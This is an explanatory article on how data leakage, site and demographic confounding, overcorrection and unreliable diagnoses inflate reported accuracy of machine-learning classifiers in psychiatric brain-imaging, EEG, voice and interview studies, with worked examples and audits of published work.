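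Shim and colleagues copied their feature-selection method from a published study of response to an antidepressant. It draws 100 random subsamples, each with 80% of the people, and keeps the features that differ significantly between the groups in enough of them. Over 100 draws, everybody influences which features are kept, including the people later used for testing if selection comes before cross-validation. When the researchers selected features that way, two classifiers averaged 77% and 80% accuracy. When they selected features inside each fold, both averaged 68%, so about a third of the apparent advantage over chance was spurious.

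### The retracted study of suicidal thoughts

In 2017 Marcel Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues reported that they could recognise suicidal thinking from brain activity. They used functional MRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen, to scan 17 young adults with suicidal thoughts and 17 controls while they thought about 30 words, such as "death", "cruelty" and "praise". A simple classifier, scored by leave-one-out cross-validation, correctly classified 31 of the 34 people (91%). Tossing a coin would match that score less than once in two million attempts, so the luck of a small test set can't explain the result.

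The classifier used only six of the 30 words and five brain regions, two from a list of about 11 for the suicidal group and three from a list of about 14 for the controls. There are about 12 billion ways to choose these words and regions. The researchers had searched for a good combination step by step, adding the word or region that best helped to tell the groups apart.

Other scientists questioned the method almost at once, in a 2018 letter. In *Reply to ‘Neural signatures to emotion-related word stimuli may vary’*, Just et al. denied that they had arrived at the classifier by trial and error. They said they had specified the stimuli, the type of classifier and the analysis settings in advance, but acknowledged that they had determined the most discriminating words afterwards.

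Dukart et al. (2021) then used the published code and data to vary six settings, such as the minimum size of a cluster of voxels, one at a time. The original value of every setting gave the highest accuracy, and even small changes often reduced accuracy substantially. It looks as if the original team chose the settings by their effect on accuracy, which they had denied. The leak in word selection could also explain this pattern. If the team searched for the best words with those settings in place, the chosen words would suit those settings better than any others.

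Dukart et al. also objected to the exclusions. The study had enrolled 79 people and dropped 45 from the main analysis because their scans did not reliably show which word they were thinking about. Just and colleagues later tested the finished classifier on the 21 excluded people with suicidal thoughts and reported 87% accuracy, but they used the original 17 controls for comparison and left out the 24 excluded controls. A classifier that labelled every noisy scan "suicidal" would also do well on that test, and only including the excluded controls could have ruled this out.

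In a published reply, Just, Cherkassky and Brent (2021) disputed the criticisms but accepted that the sample was a limitation and said a larger study was under way, according to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans*.

Meanwhile, Timothy Verstynen, another psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, had been looking for examples of prediction models for a data science course. He noticed that the published description left room for leakage. Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania tried to reproduce the result for a month and failed. Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to ‘predict’ suicidal ideation*, reran the classifier with different sets of words and regions:

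| Words | Regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original six | The original five | 91% |
| The original six | All | 65% |
| All 30 | The original five | 59% |
| All 30 | All | 41% |
| Chosen by a new search | Chosen by a new search | 32% |

The fourth row is the fairest test, because nobody used the test person's diagnosis to choose the words or regions. Its accuracy of 41% (14 of 34 people) is consistent with guessing. The scans could still contain information about suicidal thoughts, because with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 58%, and two dozen irrelevant words could hide a weak signal.

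The last row is harder to interpret because the original team had not shared its code for selecting features. Verstynen and Kording instead wrote their own search from the published description. Their search still used everybody's data, yet it found one word ("vitality") that was not among the original six, and two regions, only one of which matched. The low score is therefore evidence that the published description was not enough to reproduce the features, not an estimate of the classifier's accuracy without leakage.

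Verstynen and Kording submitted their critique in the summer of 2020, and Just's team wrote a reply. In January 2023 the journal told the critics that it would publish their article, with a retraction in place of the reply. Just, Pan and colleagues withdrew the study that April in *Retraction Note* (2023). While revising their reply, they had confirmed that their method was flawed and had overestimated accuracy "because the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset". All the authors agreed to the retraction and planned to try again with new data. Just later called the problem an "error in the statistical analysis", according to Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023). The article also reported that the study had led to a $3.8 million grant from the US National Institutes of Health.

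Simon Eickhoff, senior author on the 2021 critique, disagreed with the retraction. He told Retraction Watch that he saw "no fundamental difference" between his team's concerns and the later ones, and that he would have preferred to keep the article online together with the critiques. But readers who see the 91% in a later paper may never look up the critiques, and Rosenblatt and colleagues counted 254 citations of the study. Verstynen had not set out to get it retracted, but thought the subject important enough to press the journal for an answer. He suspected that "probably a lot of studies" from the same period have similar problems.

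### The same person in both sets

A deep neural network needs many examples, but psychiatric researchers seldom have many patients, so EEG researchers often cut each recording into short segments and treat every segment as a separate example. If they then split the segments at random, most people will have segments in both the training set and the test set. The model can learn to associate an individual's brainwaves with that person's diagnosis, which doesn't help with a new patient.

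Lee, Cheon and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of data leakage in estimating the diagnostic performance*, tested the effect of leakage with one-minute EEG recordings from 77 people with PTSD and 58 controls. A network called EEGNet reached about 80% accuracy when they kept all of a person's segments in either the training set or the test set. When they split the same segments at random, it reached 94% with 20-second segments and 98% with 5-second ones. Letting the segments overlap raised accuracy to almost 100%. When they left the recordings uncut, no person's data could end up in both sets, and every method gave about 75%.

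Leakage can inflate accuracy even when the recordings contain no brain activity. In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) studied emotion recognition from EEG, a field outside psychiatry. They compared a public dataset of human recordings with randomly labelled recordings from sensors attached to a watermelon. In the human data, accuracy was about 52% when they kept the segments of each trial together. When they split the segments at random, it rose to over 90% with six segments per trial and nearly 100% with 60. The watermelon data showed a similar pattern.

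Oversampling before the split causes the same problem. Suppose a study has 20 patients and 80 controls, and the team includes each patient four times to equalise the groups. If it then divides the 160 rows at random into five folds, a patient in the test set has about a 99% chance of having at least one identical copy in the training set. A model that looks up the most similar training example will get nearly every patient right. Oversampling methods that create artificial patients by blending real ones also leak if the blend includes a test patient. The team should split the people first and then oversample only the training set.

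### Scaling, missing data and the choice of pipeline

Scaling and imputation (filling in missing values, for instance with the median) should also come after the split. If a team calculates means or medians from everyone, people in the test set influence the numbers the model receives. But these calculations don't use the diagnosis, and one person has little effect on an average.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how different kinds of leakage affected the AUC on eight general-purpose datasets from outside psychiatry. Scaling the data before the split lowered the AUC by an average of 0.0001, and imputing missing values before the split lowered it by 0.001. Selecting features with the test labels raised the AUC by 0.019, and copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set raised it by 0.015. Most of the tasks were easy, which left little room for the AUC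 to rise, so the two increases could be larger in psychiatry. Sharma warns that other kinds of preprocessing without labels may not be as harmless as scaling and imputation were here.

A subtler leak occurs when researchers keep the pipeline with the best test score, as in Varoquaux's example of faces and places, because they are using the test labels to choose it. If they test 20 useless, unrelated classifiers on the same 40 people, the best will score about 65% on average. Real pipelines resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but researchers can also try far more than 20. When Khan and colleagues tuned a classifier's settings with the test data included, its accuracy on one emotion task was 84%, compared with 63% when they used only the training data. Nested cross-validation prevents this leak if researchers make every choice inside it.

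### Which leaks matter most

Rosenblatt and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They predicted age, reasoning ability and attention problems from connectomes, which are maps of how strongly activity in different brain regions is correlated. They used four datasets of young people, with between about 400 and 8,000 participants each, and introduced one leak at a time. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores in the smallest dataset:

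| Predicted | No leak | Features selected on everyone | 20% of people duplicated | Relatives in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

Leakage distorted the results most when the brain scans contained little signal about the outcome. The scans contained a strong signal about age, so the model learned nearly the same pattern with or without leakage. They contained almost no usable signal about attention problems, yet leaky feature selection made the model appear to predict them better than a model without leakage predicted reasoning. For many psychiatric outcomes, the signal is closer in strength to that for attention problems than to that for age.

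Having relatives in both the training and test sets made little difference, even in a sample of only twins, where it raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04. Correcting for differences between scanning sites before the split changed the correlations by at most 0.01, and removing the effects of other variables before the split lowered them. Leakage also had less effect in large samples. Leaky feature selection had the smallest effect in the dataset of about 8,000 children, probably because the same features stand out whichever children are left out.

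Two studies of neurological rather than psychiatric disease illustrate how much the effect of leakage can vary. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, tried to detect Parkinson's disease from gene activity in the blood, with 22,277 measurements from each of 59 people. Selecting measurements by how much they differed between patients and controls, before splitting the data into training and test sets, raised the AUC from 0.711 to 0.998. Selecting them by how much they varied across everyone, without using the diagnosis, had no effect. In *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers*, a study of who would develop Alzheimer's disease, leaky selection raised the score only from 0.737 to 0.773.

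### Audits of published work

Racz and Csukly audited 95 papers containing 119 separate evaluations in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (August 2026). They found leakage in 74 evaluations and none in 25, and could not tell for the other 20. The median accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without it. The two groups of evaluations used different methods and data, so leakage may not account for the whole gap. However, six of the papers evaluated the same data both with and without leakage, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 99% to 88%, when they split the data by person.

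Racz and Csukly then ran their own tests on three public datasets. A classifier made of many decision trees scored 94–97% when they split the data by segment and 65–82% when they split it by person. A more advanced model does not protect against leakage, since they also tested a recent foundation model, pretrained on a large collection of EEG recordings, and its score fell from 89–98% to 59–83%.

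Leaky feature selection had a smaller effect, which depended on how many features it kept. It added 7 to 10 points when it reduced several hundred features to ten, but made a negligible difference to the decision trees, where it kept half of them. That makes sense, since choosing ten features from hundreds leaves much more room for chance than discarding the weaker half.

The audit also points to leakage across studies. Of the 95 papers, 43 used the same public dataset, which contains 14 people with schizophrenia and 14 controls. Even if every team split the data correctly, each could see which methods had scored well on those 28 people and build on them. Researchers would then collectively be choosing methods by their test scores. Only three of the 95 papers came with code, so outsiders can seldom check how a team arrived at its result.

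In October 2026, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues published *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, an audit of a single autism pipeline that had reported a balanced accuracy of 99.9%. They reran its code, reproduced the figure and found five leaks. The largest came from two questionnaire datasets that the pipeline had combined with brain scans. In both, the label "autism" meant that a person's answers to ten questions summed to more than a threshold. The same ten answers were among the features, so the model could predict the label by adding them up.

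Removing the questionnaires lowered balanced accuracy by 36 points. It fell another 8 points when Ubaida and colleagues replaced the outputs that the code had generated from the labels with genuine model outputs and selected the model without the test site. Correcting for site differences on the training data alone lowered it by about 1 more. After they closed all five leaks and switched to the best remaining system, which recovered 9 points, balanced accuracy was 63%. That score came from 871 people at 17 sites, with each site tested by a model trained only on the others.

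## Confounding: when the model learns something other than the disorder

A classifier trained on a large sample with no leakage may still have learned nothing about the disorder. This happens when a confounder, such as age, differs between patients and controls and also affects the features.

Suppose two hospitals pool their brain scans. Hospital A has a depression clinic and contributes 80 patients and 20 controls. Hospital B recruits mostly from the general public and contributes 20 patients and 80 controls. Hospital A's scanner makes the cortex look slightly thicker than Hospital B's does. A classifier that labels everyone from A "patient" and everyone from B "control" is correct for 160 of the 200 people, or 80%.

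Cross-validation gives the same 80%, because a random split puts people from both hospitals in every fold. With 100 times as many people, the score is still 80%, with a smaller standard error. The classifier fails at hospital C. If all the scans there resemble those from A, it labels everyone a patient, and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

A classifier may rely on the hospital even when the scans contain a real signal of the disorder. Logistic regression adds up evidence in log odds. At hospital A the odds of being a patient are 4 to 1, so the hospital adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to the score. If a brain measurement differs by 0.2 standard deviations between the groups, it changes the score of someone one standard deviation from the midpoint by only 0.2, about a seventh as much as the hospital does.

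The shuffling test for leakage also fails to detect this confounding. If the team shuffles the diagnoses of all 200 people, the link between hospital and diagnosis disappears, accuracy drops to 50%, and the original 80% looks genuine. The team should instead shuffle within each hospital. Hospital A then still has 80 "patients" and Hospital B still has 20, so the classifier scores 80% even on shuffled labels.

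### Depression in 30 cohorts

*Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in structural brain scans of 2,288 people with depression and 3,077 controls. The scans came from 30 cohorts in the ENIGMA consortium, which pools data from research groups around the world. The data for each person comprised 152 features: the thickness and surface area of 68 cortical regions, and the volumes of 16 deeper structures.

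The researchers trained eight classifiers, including an elastic net, several SVMs and a random forest, and divided the data into ten folds in two ways. The first split put people from every cohort in every fold, with similar ages and proportions of women across folds. The second kept each cohort whole within a single fold, so the classifiers were always tested on sites absent from their training data. The researchers repeated both analyses after applying ComBat, a method that adjusts the data from each site to a common average and spread. The table shows the range of balanced accuracy across the eight classifiers.

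| Folds | Unadjusted data | After ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Sites mixed across folds | 61–64% | 51–53% |
| Whole sites held out | 50–53% | 51–52% |

Belov and colleagues' classifiers beat chance by a useful margin only when they could use differences between sites, although the team had expected ComBat to improve the results. An SVM could identify a person's site from the same features much better than it could identify depression, and it was best at identifying the type of scanner. After ComBat, the classifiers could no longer distinguish the sites.

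Site can help predict depression only if the proportion of patients varies between sites. It ranged from 23% to 100%, and four cohorts had no controls. To remove this variation, Belov and colleagues dropped the cohorts without controls, equalised the numbers of patients and controls in each remaining cohort, and mixed the sites across folds as before. The scanners still differed, but site no longer predicted the diagnosis. Balanced accuracy fell from 61% to 53%.

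The published cohort sizes show how much a classifier could gain from site alone. Suppose a rule uses no brain data and labels everyone in a cohort "patient" if the cohort's share of patients is above the overall average of 43%, and "control" otherwise. It correctly labels 1,512 of the 2,288 patients and 2,092 of the 3,077 controls, for a balanced accuracy of 67%. All eight classifiers had a lower balanced accuracy using 152 brain measurements.

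These results also cast doubt on the 61% accuracy that Flint and colleagues obtained from 1,868 scans. Belov and colleagues point out that earlier large studies, including that one, had not addressed site effects, so some of that modest accuracy may have reflected differences between scanners.

Site effects can also create false differences between subgroups. With sites mixed, balanced accuracy was 71.6% when the patients were all taking antidepressants and 56.4% when none were. This gap almost disappeared after ComBat (53.4% and 52.9%) and when whole sites were held out without ComBat (56.0% and 56.4%). The original gap therefore does not show that the drugs, or the more severe illness for which doctors prescribe them, visibly affect the brain.

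A later study offers a likely explanation. Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, used many of the same cohorts and list how many patients in each were taking antidepressants. In one large German cohort, 312 of 1,249 people had depression, but only 54 of those 312 were taking antidepressants. If researchers leave out the unmedicated patients, the share of patients in that cohort falls from 25% to 5%, and knowing that someone belongs to the cohort becomes more useful for predicting their diagnosis.

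The later study mainly tested whether more detailed scans and a more powerful model would do better. It had 7,012 participants from 31 sites and measured the thickness and folding of the cortex at about 75,000 points instead of averaging over regions. DenseNet, a deep neural network designed for images, had a balanced accuracy of 58% with sites mixed and 51% on unseen sites. A linear SVM scored 55% and 53%.

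After ComBat, the SVM fell to 48% with sites mixed, but DenseNet stayed at 56%. DenseNet scored only 51% on unseen sites, so the 56% probably did not reflect depression. ComBat equalises the mean and variance of each feature separately, so a deep network may still be able to recognise a site from how features combine.

### Movement, medication, age and sex

Besides scan site, movement in the scanner can be a confounder, because it distorts the images and patients tend to move more than controls. *Extracting interpretable signatures of whole-brain dynamics through systematic comparison* (2024) reports that patients moved more in two psychiatric datasets, but that movement was associated with how much brain activity varied over time only in the autism dataset. A confounder must be related to both the diagnosis and the features, so movement was a threat for that measure only in the autism dataset.

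*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) examined an autism classifier trained on the same collection of scans. The classifier used correlations between activity in different brain regions and had an AUC of 0.71. Diagnosis accounted for 12.6% of the variance in its output, and head movement for 11.1%. Autistic participants moved slightly more, so some association between movement and output was inevitable. But if diagnosis had been the only link between the two, movement would have accounted for about 0.4% of the variance.

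Spisak proposes a formal test for this, which shuffles the movement values among people many times while preserving their relationship with the diagnosis, and counts how often the shuffled values match the classifier's output as closely as the real ones do. Here the shuffled values did so less than once in 10,000 shuffles. Correcting the features for movement lowered the AUC only to 0.69 or 0.70, depending on the method, so most of the accuracy did not depend on movement. The uncorrected classifier would still be more likely to call a person autistic if they moved more.

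Medication is harder to deal with, because patients often take drugs that healthy controls never take. *ENIGMA and global neuroscience* (2020) describes a classifier for bipolar disorder that beat chance in 3,020 people from 13 cohorts. It was more often right about people who had taken anticonvulsants, which doctors prescribe as mood stabilisers. It may have been detecting the drug rather than the disorder, or the people on anticonvulsants may have been more severely ill. Comparing patients with healthy controls can't show which explanation is right, so researchers would need unmedicated patients or people who take the same drugs for epilepsy.

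Age and sex are confounders in many studies, because most disorders are more common in some groups than in others. The ADHD-200 Global Competition of 2011 is the best-known demonstration of how well a classifier can perform using such facts. The organisers gave 21 teams data on 776 young people, including scans of brain activity at rest. The teams had to classify another 197 people as controls or as having one of two types of ADHD.

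The most accurate entry in the ADHD-200 competition did not use the brain scans. In *ADHD-200 Global Competition*, Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012) report that they tried dozens of ways to diagnose ADHD from brain activity, and that none worked as well as a logistic classifier given each person's site, age, sex, handedness and IQ scores. That classifier was right 62.5% of the time. The best imaging entry, from Johns Hopkins University, was right 60.5% of the time, and labelling everyone a control would have been right about 55% of the time. The top two entries differed by about four people, which could easily be chance. More importantly, 21 teams had scans of hundreds of people, and none used them to beat the classifier that ignored them.

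The classifier's information came from differences between the groups in the training data. Of the people with the combined type of ADHD, 82% were male, compared with 52% of controls, and their average IQ was about 7 points lower. Two sites, in Pittsburgh and St Louis, had contributed only controls. A classifier could therefore learn that people scanned in Pittsburgh don't have ADHD. That rule was wrong for four of the nine people from Pittsburgh in the test set whose diagnoses the organisers later released.

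The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, whom Brown and colleagues quote, concluded more broadly that because brain scans contain information about age and sex, an imaging classifier that appears to detect ADHD may only be detecting that somebody is a boy. Sex is a good predictor if the only aim is to predict, since boys receive the diagnosis more often, but a scan is then worth its cost only if it improves on details a parent could quickly write down, such as age and sex. Brown and colleagues recommend that every imaging study also test a model given only personal characteristics. This check takes little effort and reveals confounding by anything the researchers have recorded.

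Voice recordings also need to be checked for confounding. *Exploring voice as a digital phenotype in adults with ADHD* (2025) predicted speakers' sex from voice features with an AUC of 0.98. Its predictions of age and education correlated with the true values at 0.52 and 0.33. Sex and education were also associated with ADHD in the sample, so a classifier could have inferred either one from the voice and used it to guess the diagnosis.

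### Depression interviews and the interviewer's questions

In interview transcripts, the confounder can be the interviewer's words. Many researchers have trained depression classifiers on DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews conducted by an animated character called Ellie. A human operator controlled Ellie and chose what she said from 191 questions and remarks. The labels came from participants' scores on a depression questionnaire. Several teams reported better results when they included Ellie's side of the conversation, and argued that it gave useful context for the answers.

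Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested this by training the same models on each side of the conversation separately. One was Longformer, a language model for long documents, and the other was a graph network that relies on individual words. They scored the models on 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed people, using the F1 score. For the depressed group this is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

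where TP is the number of depressed people correctly identified, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of depressed people missed. The table gives the average of this score and the equivalent score for controls, with the corresponding number of mistakes in brackets.

| Text used | Longformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's answers | 0.72 (9) | 0.85 (5) |
| Ellie's prompts | 0.84 (5) | 0.88 (4) |
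| Both models must agree on "depressed" | 0.79 (6) | 0.90 (3) |

The graph network's results using Ellie's words and using the participants' words differ by the classification of one person. But even equal scores would be remarkable, because a model trained on Ellie's prompts has no access to anything the participants said.

The follow-up questions explain this. Ellie asked people whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression. If they said yes, she asked how long ago and whether they still went to therapy. The graph network relied on a few such questions, most of them in the second half of the interview. Longformer scored 0.84 with only the second half of Ellie's prompts and 0.60 with only the first half.

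The prompts therefore do contain real information, but the participant has just given it to the interviewer. A clinic would not need a classifier to learn that a patient has been diagnosed with depression. The shortcut would also fail if the interviewer asked everyone the same questions, or with people whose depression had not yet been diagnosed, the group that screening is most meant to find.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso et al., 2026) found a larger gap in ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls. Longformer scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participant's. The two groups had been matched on age, sex and education, and the interviewers had been told to say as little as possible. The graph network picked out questions about family, work and the past week. Human interviewers may have spoken differently to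 people they could tell were unwell, although the study did not test this.

The results for DAIC-WOZ were less stable. Watawana and colleagues also scored their models on its 47 official test interviews, which they had not used to choose settings. The graph network's score fell from 0.88 to 0.62 with Ellie's prompts, and from 0.85 to 0.59 with the participant's answers. Longformer scored 0.53 with the prompts and 0.68 with the answers, a reversal of its earlier advantage with the prompts. The earlier scores came from the best of several configurations on 35 people, and this kind of selection inflates accuracy. Interviewer prompts can reveal the diagnosis, but how much they help models classify new interviews is uncertain.

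### What better study designs can and cannot fix

The simplest protection against site effects is to hold out whole sites, as Belov and colleagues did. Relying on scanner differences between the training sites then doesn't raise a classifier's measured accuracy. Accuracy doesn't always fall to chance under this test. The autism pipeline that Ubaida and colleagues repaired still had a balanced accuracy of 63% when they tested it on one unseen site after another.

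However, this design exposes only confounders that vary between sites. If patients in every hospital move more than controls, or take drugs that controls don't, a classifier that relies on movement or medication will still pass the test. A low score is also ambiguous, because the disorder may have no detectable effect on the brain, or differences between scanners may be hiding a real one.

Matching removes a confounder by making the groups alike. In the two-hospital example, the team could keep 20 patients and 20 controls from each hospital, and the scanner would no longer predict the diagnosis, but the team would lose 120 of its 200 people. Matching also works only for recorded variables, and matching the groups in ANDROIDS did not stop the models from using the interviewer's questions. Hamdan, Love and colleagues add in *Confound-leakage* (2023) that this selection can artificially raise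 the test score if it happens to discard the people who are hardest to classify.

### Overcorrection

Instead of discarding people, researchers can try to correct the data. ComBat assumes that a feature *x*, measured at site *s*, is the sum of several parts:

x = α + βz + γ_s + δ_s ε

Here α is the overall average, *z* stands for characteristics whose effects the researchers want to keep, such as age and sex, γ_s is the site's shift, δ_s is its spread, and ε is everything else about the person. ComBat estimates these quantities and replaces *x* with

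α + βz + (x − α − βz − γ_s)/δ_s

ComBat can remove part of the disorder's effect along with the site effect if some sites have a higher proportion of patients than others. Suppose depression changes a measurement by an amount *d*. If 80% of the people scanned at hospital A are patients and 20% at hospital B, the hospitals' averages differ by 0.6*d* even with identical scanners. ComBat treats this difference as part of the site effect and removes it. Afterwards, the average difference between all patients and all controls is only 0.64*d*. If *d* was half a standard deviation, the AUC for that measurement falls from 0.64 to 0.59. In a cohort made up entirely of patients, the correction removes the whole effect of the disorder.

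Including the diagnosis in *z* would prevent this, and is a reasonable choice in a study that only compares group averages. *Increased power by harmonizing structural MRI site differences* (Radua, Vieta and colleagues, 2020) found that ComBat made such comparisons more powerful. A classifier study can't include the diagnosis, because the team would need the test participants' diagnoses to correct their scans, which is leakage.

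Belov and colleagues acknowledge that ComBat may have removed real differences along with the site effects. But overcorrection is unlikely to be the main reason for their low accuracy, because accuracy was about 51% when they held out whole sites without using ComBat. They also trained and tested classifiers within single cohorts, where there are no site differences to correct, and the larger cohorts gave accuracies of 50–55%.

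ComBat can also remove too little. When Spisak applied it to the autism scans, the classifier's output was still associated with the site. To use ComBat, a clinic would first have to scan a batch of people to estimate its own shift and spread. If most of them were patients, the correction would also remove part of the disorder's effect on the scans, which the classifier needs to detect.

### When removing a confounder puts it back

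The most common correction is confound regression. For each feature, researchers fit a line that predicts the feature from the confounder and keep only the residual, the part the line doesn't explain. If a classifier had been relying on the confounder, its accuracy should fall. Hamdan and colleagues found that accuracy can rise instead, because the procedure can add information about the confounder to the features.

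A small example shows how. Suppose a questionnaire has a yes–no item, scored 1 or 0, which is practically useless: 50% of people with depression say yes, and 52% of people without. Regression on depression subtracts the group's average from each answer:

| | Answered no | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Not depressed | −0.52 | 0.48 |

The average is now zero in both groups, as intended. But the item now has four possible values instead of two, and each belongs to only one group. A decision tree can split the answers at 0, then add a cut-off between −0.52 and −0.50 and another between 0.48 and 0.50, and so identify exactly who has depression. If depression is correlated with the diagnosis the tree is meant to predict, these cut-offs will help predict that too. A linear classifier can exploit this pattern much less, since it gives each feature a single weight and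 can't treat neighbouring values in opposite ways.

Fitting the regression on the training set alone doesn't stop information about the confounder from getting into the corrected features, because the team has to use each test person's value of the confounder to make the correction.

Hamdan and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an extreme case, treating the label itself as the confounder. They used bank data to predict which customers would open a deposit account. After they shuffled every feature so that none contained any information, a decision tree had an AUC of 0.48. When they then regressed out the label, the AUC rose to 0.99. On ten standard datasets with unshuffled features, removing the label improved the performance of decision trees in eight cases and random forests in seven.

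The 2022 preprint of *Confound-leakage* describes a random forest that classified ADHD from 6,016 speech features in 126 people, half of whom had the disorder. Its AUC was 0.71. This rose to 0.86 when the researchers regressed age, sex, education and depression scores out of the features, and to 0.91 when they regressed out only depression. They then shuffled the features, so that these no longer had anything to do with the speaker, and regressed out depression again. The AUC was 0.84. People with ADHD had higher depression scores, and the random forest was recovering those scores from the residuals.

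A team can look for confound leakage by comparing its results with and without the correction, and by repeating the correction on shuffled features. A rise in accuracy after correction suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because removing a confounder can also remove noise. When Spisak regressed out site from the autism scans, for example, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.75, and the test showed no remaining association with site. Shuffling can also miss some kinds of leakage, and Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that rules it out.

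Two studies from 2025 applied the comparison to speech. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* used speech to predict scores on a test of attention and mental flexibility. The predictions were slightly better after the researchers corrected for sex, age and education, and the researchers concluded that the correction had probably caused confound leakage. In the study of voice and adult ADHD, the AUC changed by no more than 0.05 when the researchers left out the correction, so confound leakage can't have contributed much to the results.

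## Unreliable diagnoses and weak signals

Winter, Blanke and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning–Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, tried to test fairly whether classifiers could detect depression. They had 856 people with current or past depression and 945 controls from the German cities of Marburg and Münster. Both sites used the same study protocol and closely matched scanner settings. The diagnoses came from structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks a fixed set of questions. Feature selection, scaling and tuning took place inside nested cross-validation. The classifiers' accuracies ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%.

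Winter and colleagues' 2023 preprint reports the same range but 2.4 million models, compared with 4 million in the published paper. The published version added analyses within each site and a partial replication in another 1,198 people, which probably explains most of the difference.

Nearly all the fits in these totals were made during tuning. According to the preprint's supplement, the team tried 330 combinations of feature selection, classifier and settings. With ten folds at both levels of cross-validation, that makes 33,000 fits, and refitting the best version of each of six classifiers in each outer fold adds 60. Repeating this for 12 sets of scan data and six groups of people gives 33,060 × 12 × 6 = 2,380,320 fits. These produce only 6 × 12 × 6 = 432 average accuracies to compare, one for each combination of classifier, scan data set and group. The large number of fits is evidence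 of thorough tuning, so bad settings are an unlikely reason for the low scores.

The table shows the preprint's best balanced accuracy for each kind of data. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a person's risk.

| Data | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brain anatomy | 55.3% |
| White-matter connections | 54.9% |
| Brain activity while matching faces | 55.6% |
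| Brain activity at rest | 62.0% |
| All scan types, features merged | 57.2% |
| All scan types, majority vote of the models | 61.1% |
| Polygenic score for depression | 58.4% |
| Questionnaire on childhood maltreatment | 70.5% |
| Questionnaire on social support | 70.6% |

Combining scan types did not improve accuracy. Winter and colleagues suspect that the types carried overlapping information, because the more accurate ones tended to give similar predictions about the same people.

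Each questionnaire outperformed every MRI scan by more than 8 points. Depressed people may remember their childhood more bleakly, and depression can make people lose friends, so these scores don't establish that maltreatment or isolation caused the illness. But that doesn't matter for a blind model, which is judged only on how well it predicts.

Narrowing the groups did not improve the results either. Winter and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for currently ill patients, patients with repeated hospital stays, men, women, and people aged 24 to 28. The best result was 61.7%. Some of these groups were small (297 patients had repeated hospital stays), so having less training data could partly explain the lack of improvement.

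When the team refitted the best type of model on 100 resampled training sets, it misclassified patients with more severe symptoms less often. The frequency of errors for each person had a correlation of −0.20 with the clinician's rating of severity, and Winter and colleagues suggest that severity could help to identify subgroups. However, the correlation with the amount of psychiatric medication was just as strong, at −0.21, so some of the 62% accuracy may reflect medication, as with the bipolar classifier and anticonvulsants.

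### When two clinicians disagree

Another possible explanation is that the diagnoses were wrong. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient. Their agreement on major depression, measured by kappa, was only 0.28.

Kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 people and each diagnoses depression in 30. If they diagnosed at random, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of people. A kappa of 0.28 means they agree on about 70%. Of the 30 people the first clinician diagnoses with depression, the second gives the same diagnosis to only about 15.

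Unreliable labels limit how accurate even a perfect classifier can appear. Suppose each clinician's diagnosis has a correlation *c* with the patient's true condition, and the two clinicians err independently. The correlation between their diagnoses is then *c*². If both diagnose depression equally often, this correlation equals the kappa of 0.28, so *c* is √0.28, or 0.53. A test that always identified the patient's true condition would therefore have a correlation of only 0.53 with a clinician's diagnosis.

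To convert a correlation *r* into balanced accuracy, let φ be the share of people with the diagnosis and β the share that the classifier labels "patient":

balanced accuracy = ½ + (r/2) × √[β(1 − β) / (φ(1 − φ))]

If the classifier labels as many people "patient" as have the diagnosis, the square root is 1 and the formula becomes (1 + r)/2. The perfect test would score (1 + 0.53)/2, or about 76%.

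A classifier can exceed this limit if it learns the clinicians' mistakes. For example, if clinicians tend to overlook depression in men, a classifier that can tell a man's brain from a woman's will predict the diagnosis better than a test that detects depression itself.

The same reasoning allows researchers to estimate how a classifier would score against perfect diagnoses. They divide its observed correlation by the square root of the labels' reliability, a calculation known as the attenuation correction. The best single model in the preprint, an SVM using correlations between brain regions at rest, had a balanced accuracy of 61.5% and a correlation of 0.23 with the diagnosis:

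0.23 / √0.28 = 0.43

This corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 72%. Winter and colleagues corrected each fold separately and averaged the results, which gave 71.8%. They also tried correcting for unreliable scans. If the scans had a reliability of 0.5, the balanced accuracy would be 66.3%.

Winter and colleagues concluded in the preprint that better reliability "might only have a minor positive effect", and in the published abstract that performance did not significantly improve. This is an odd description of their own numbers, since the correction nearly doubles the score's margin above chance, from 11.5 to 21.8 points.

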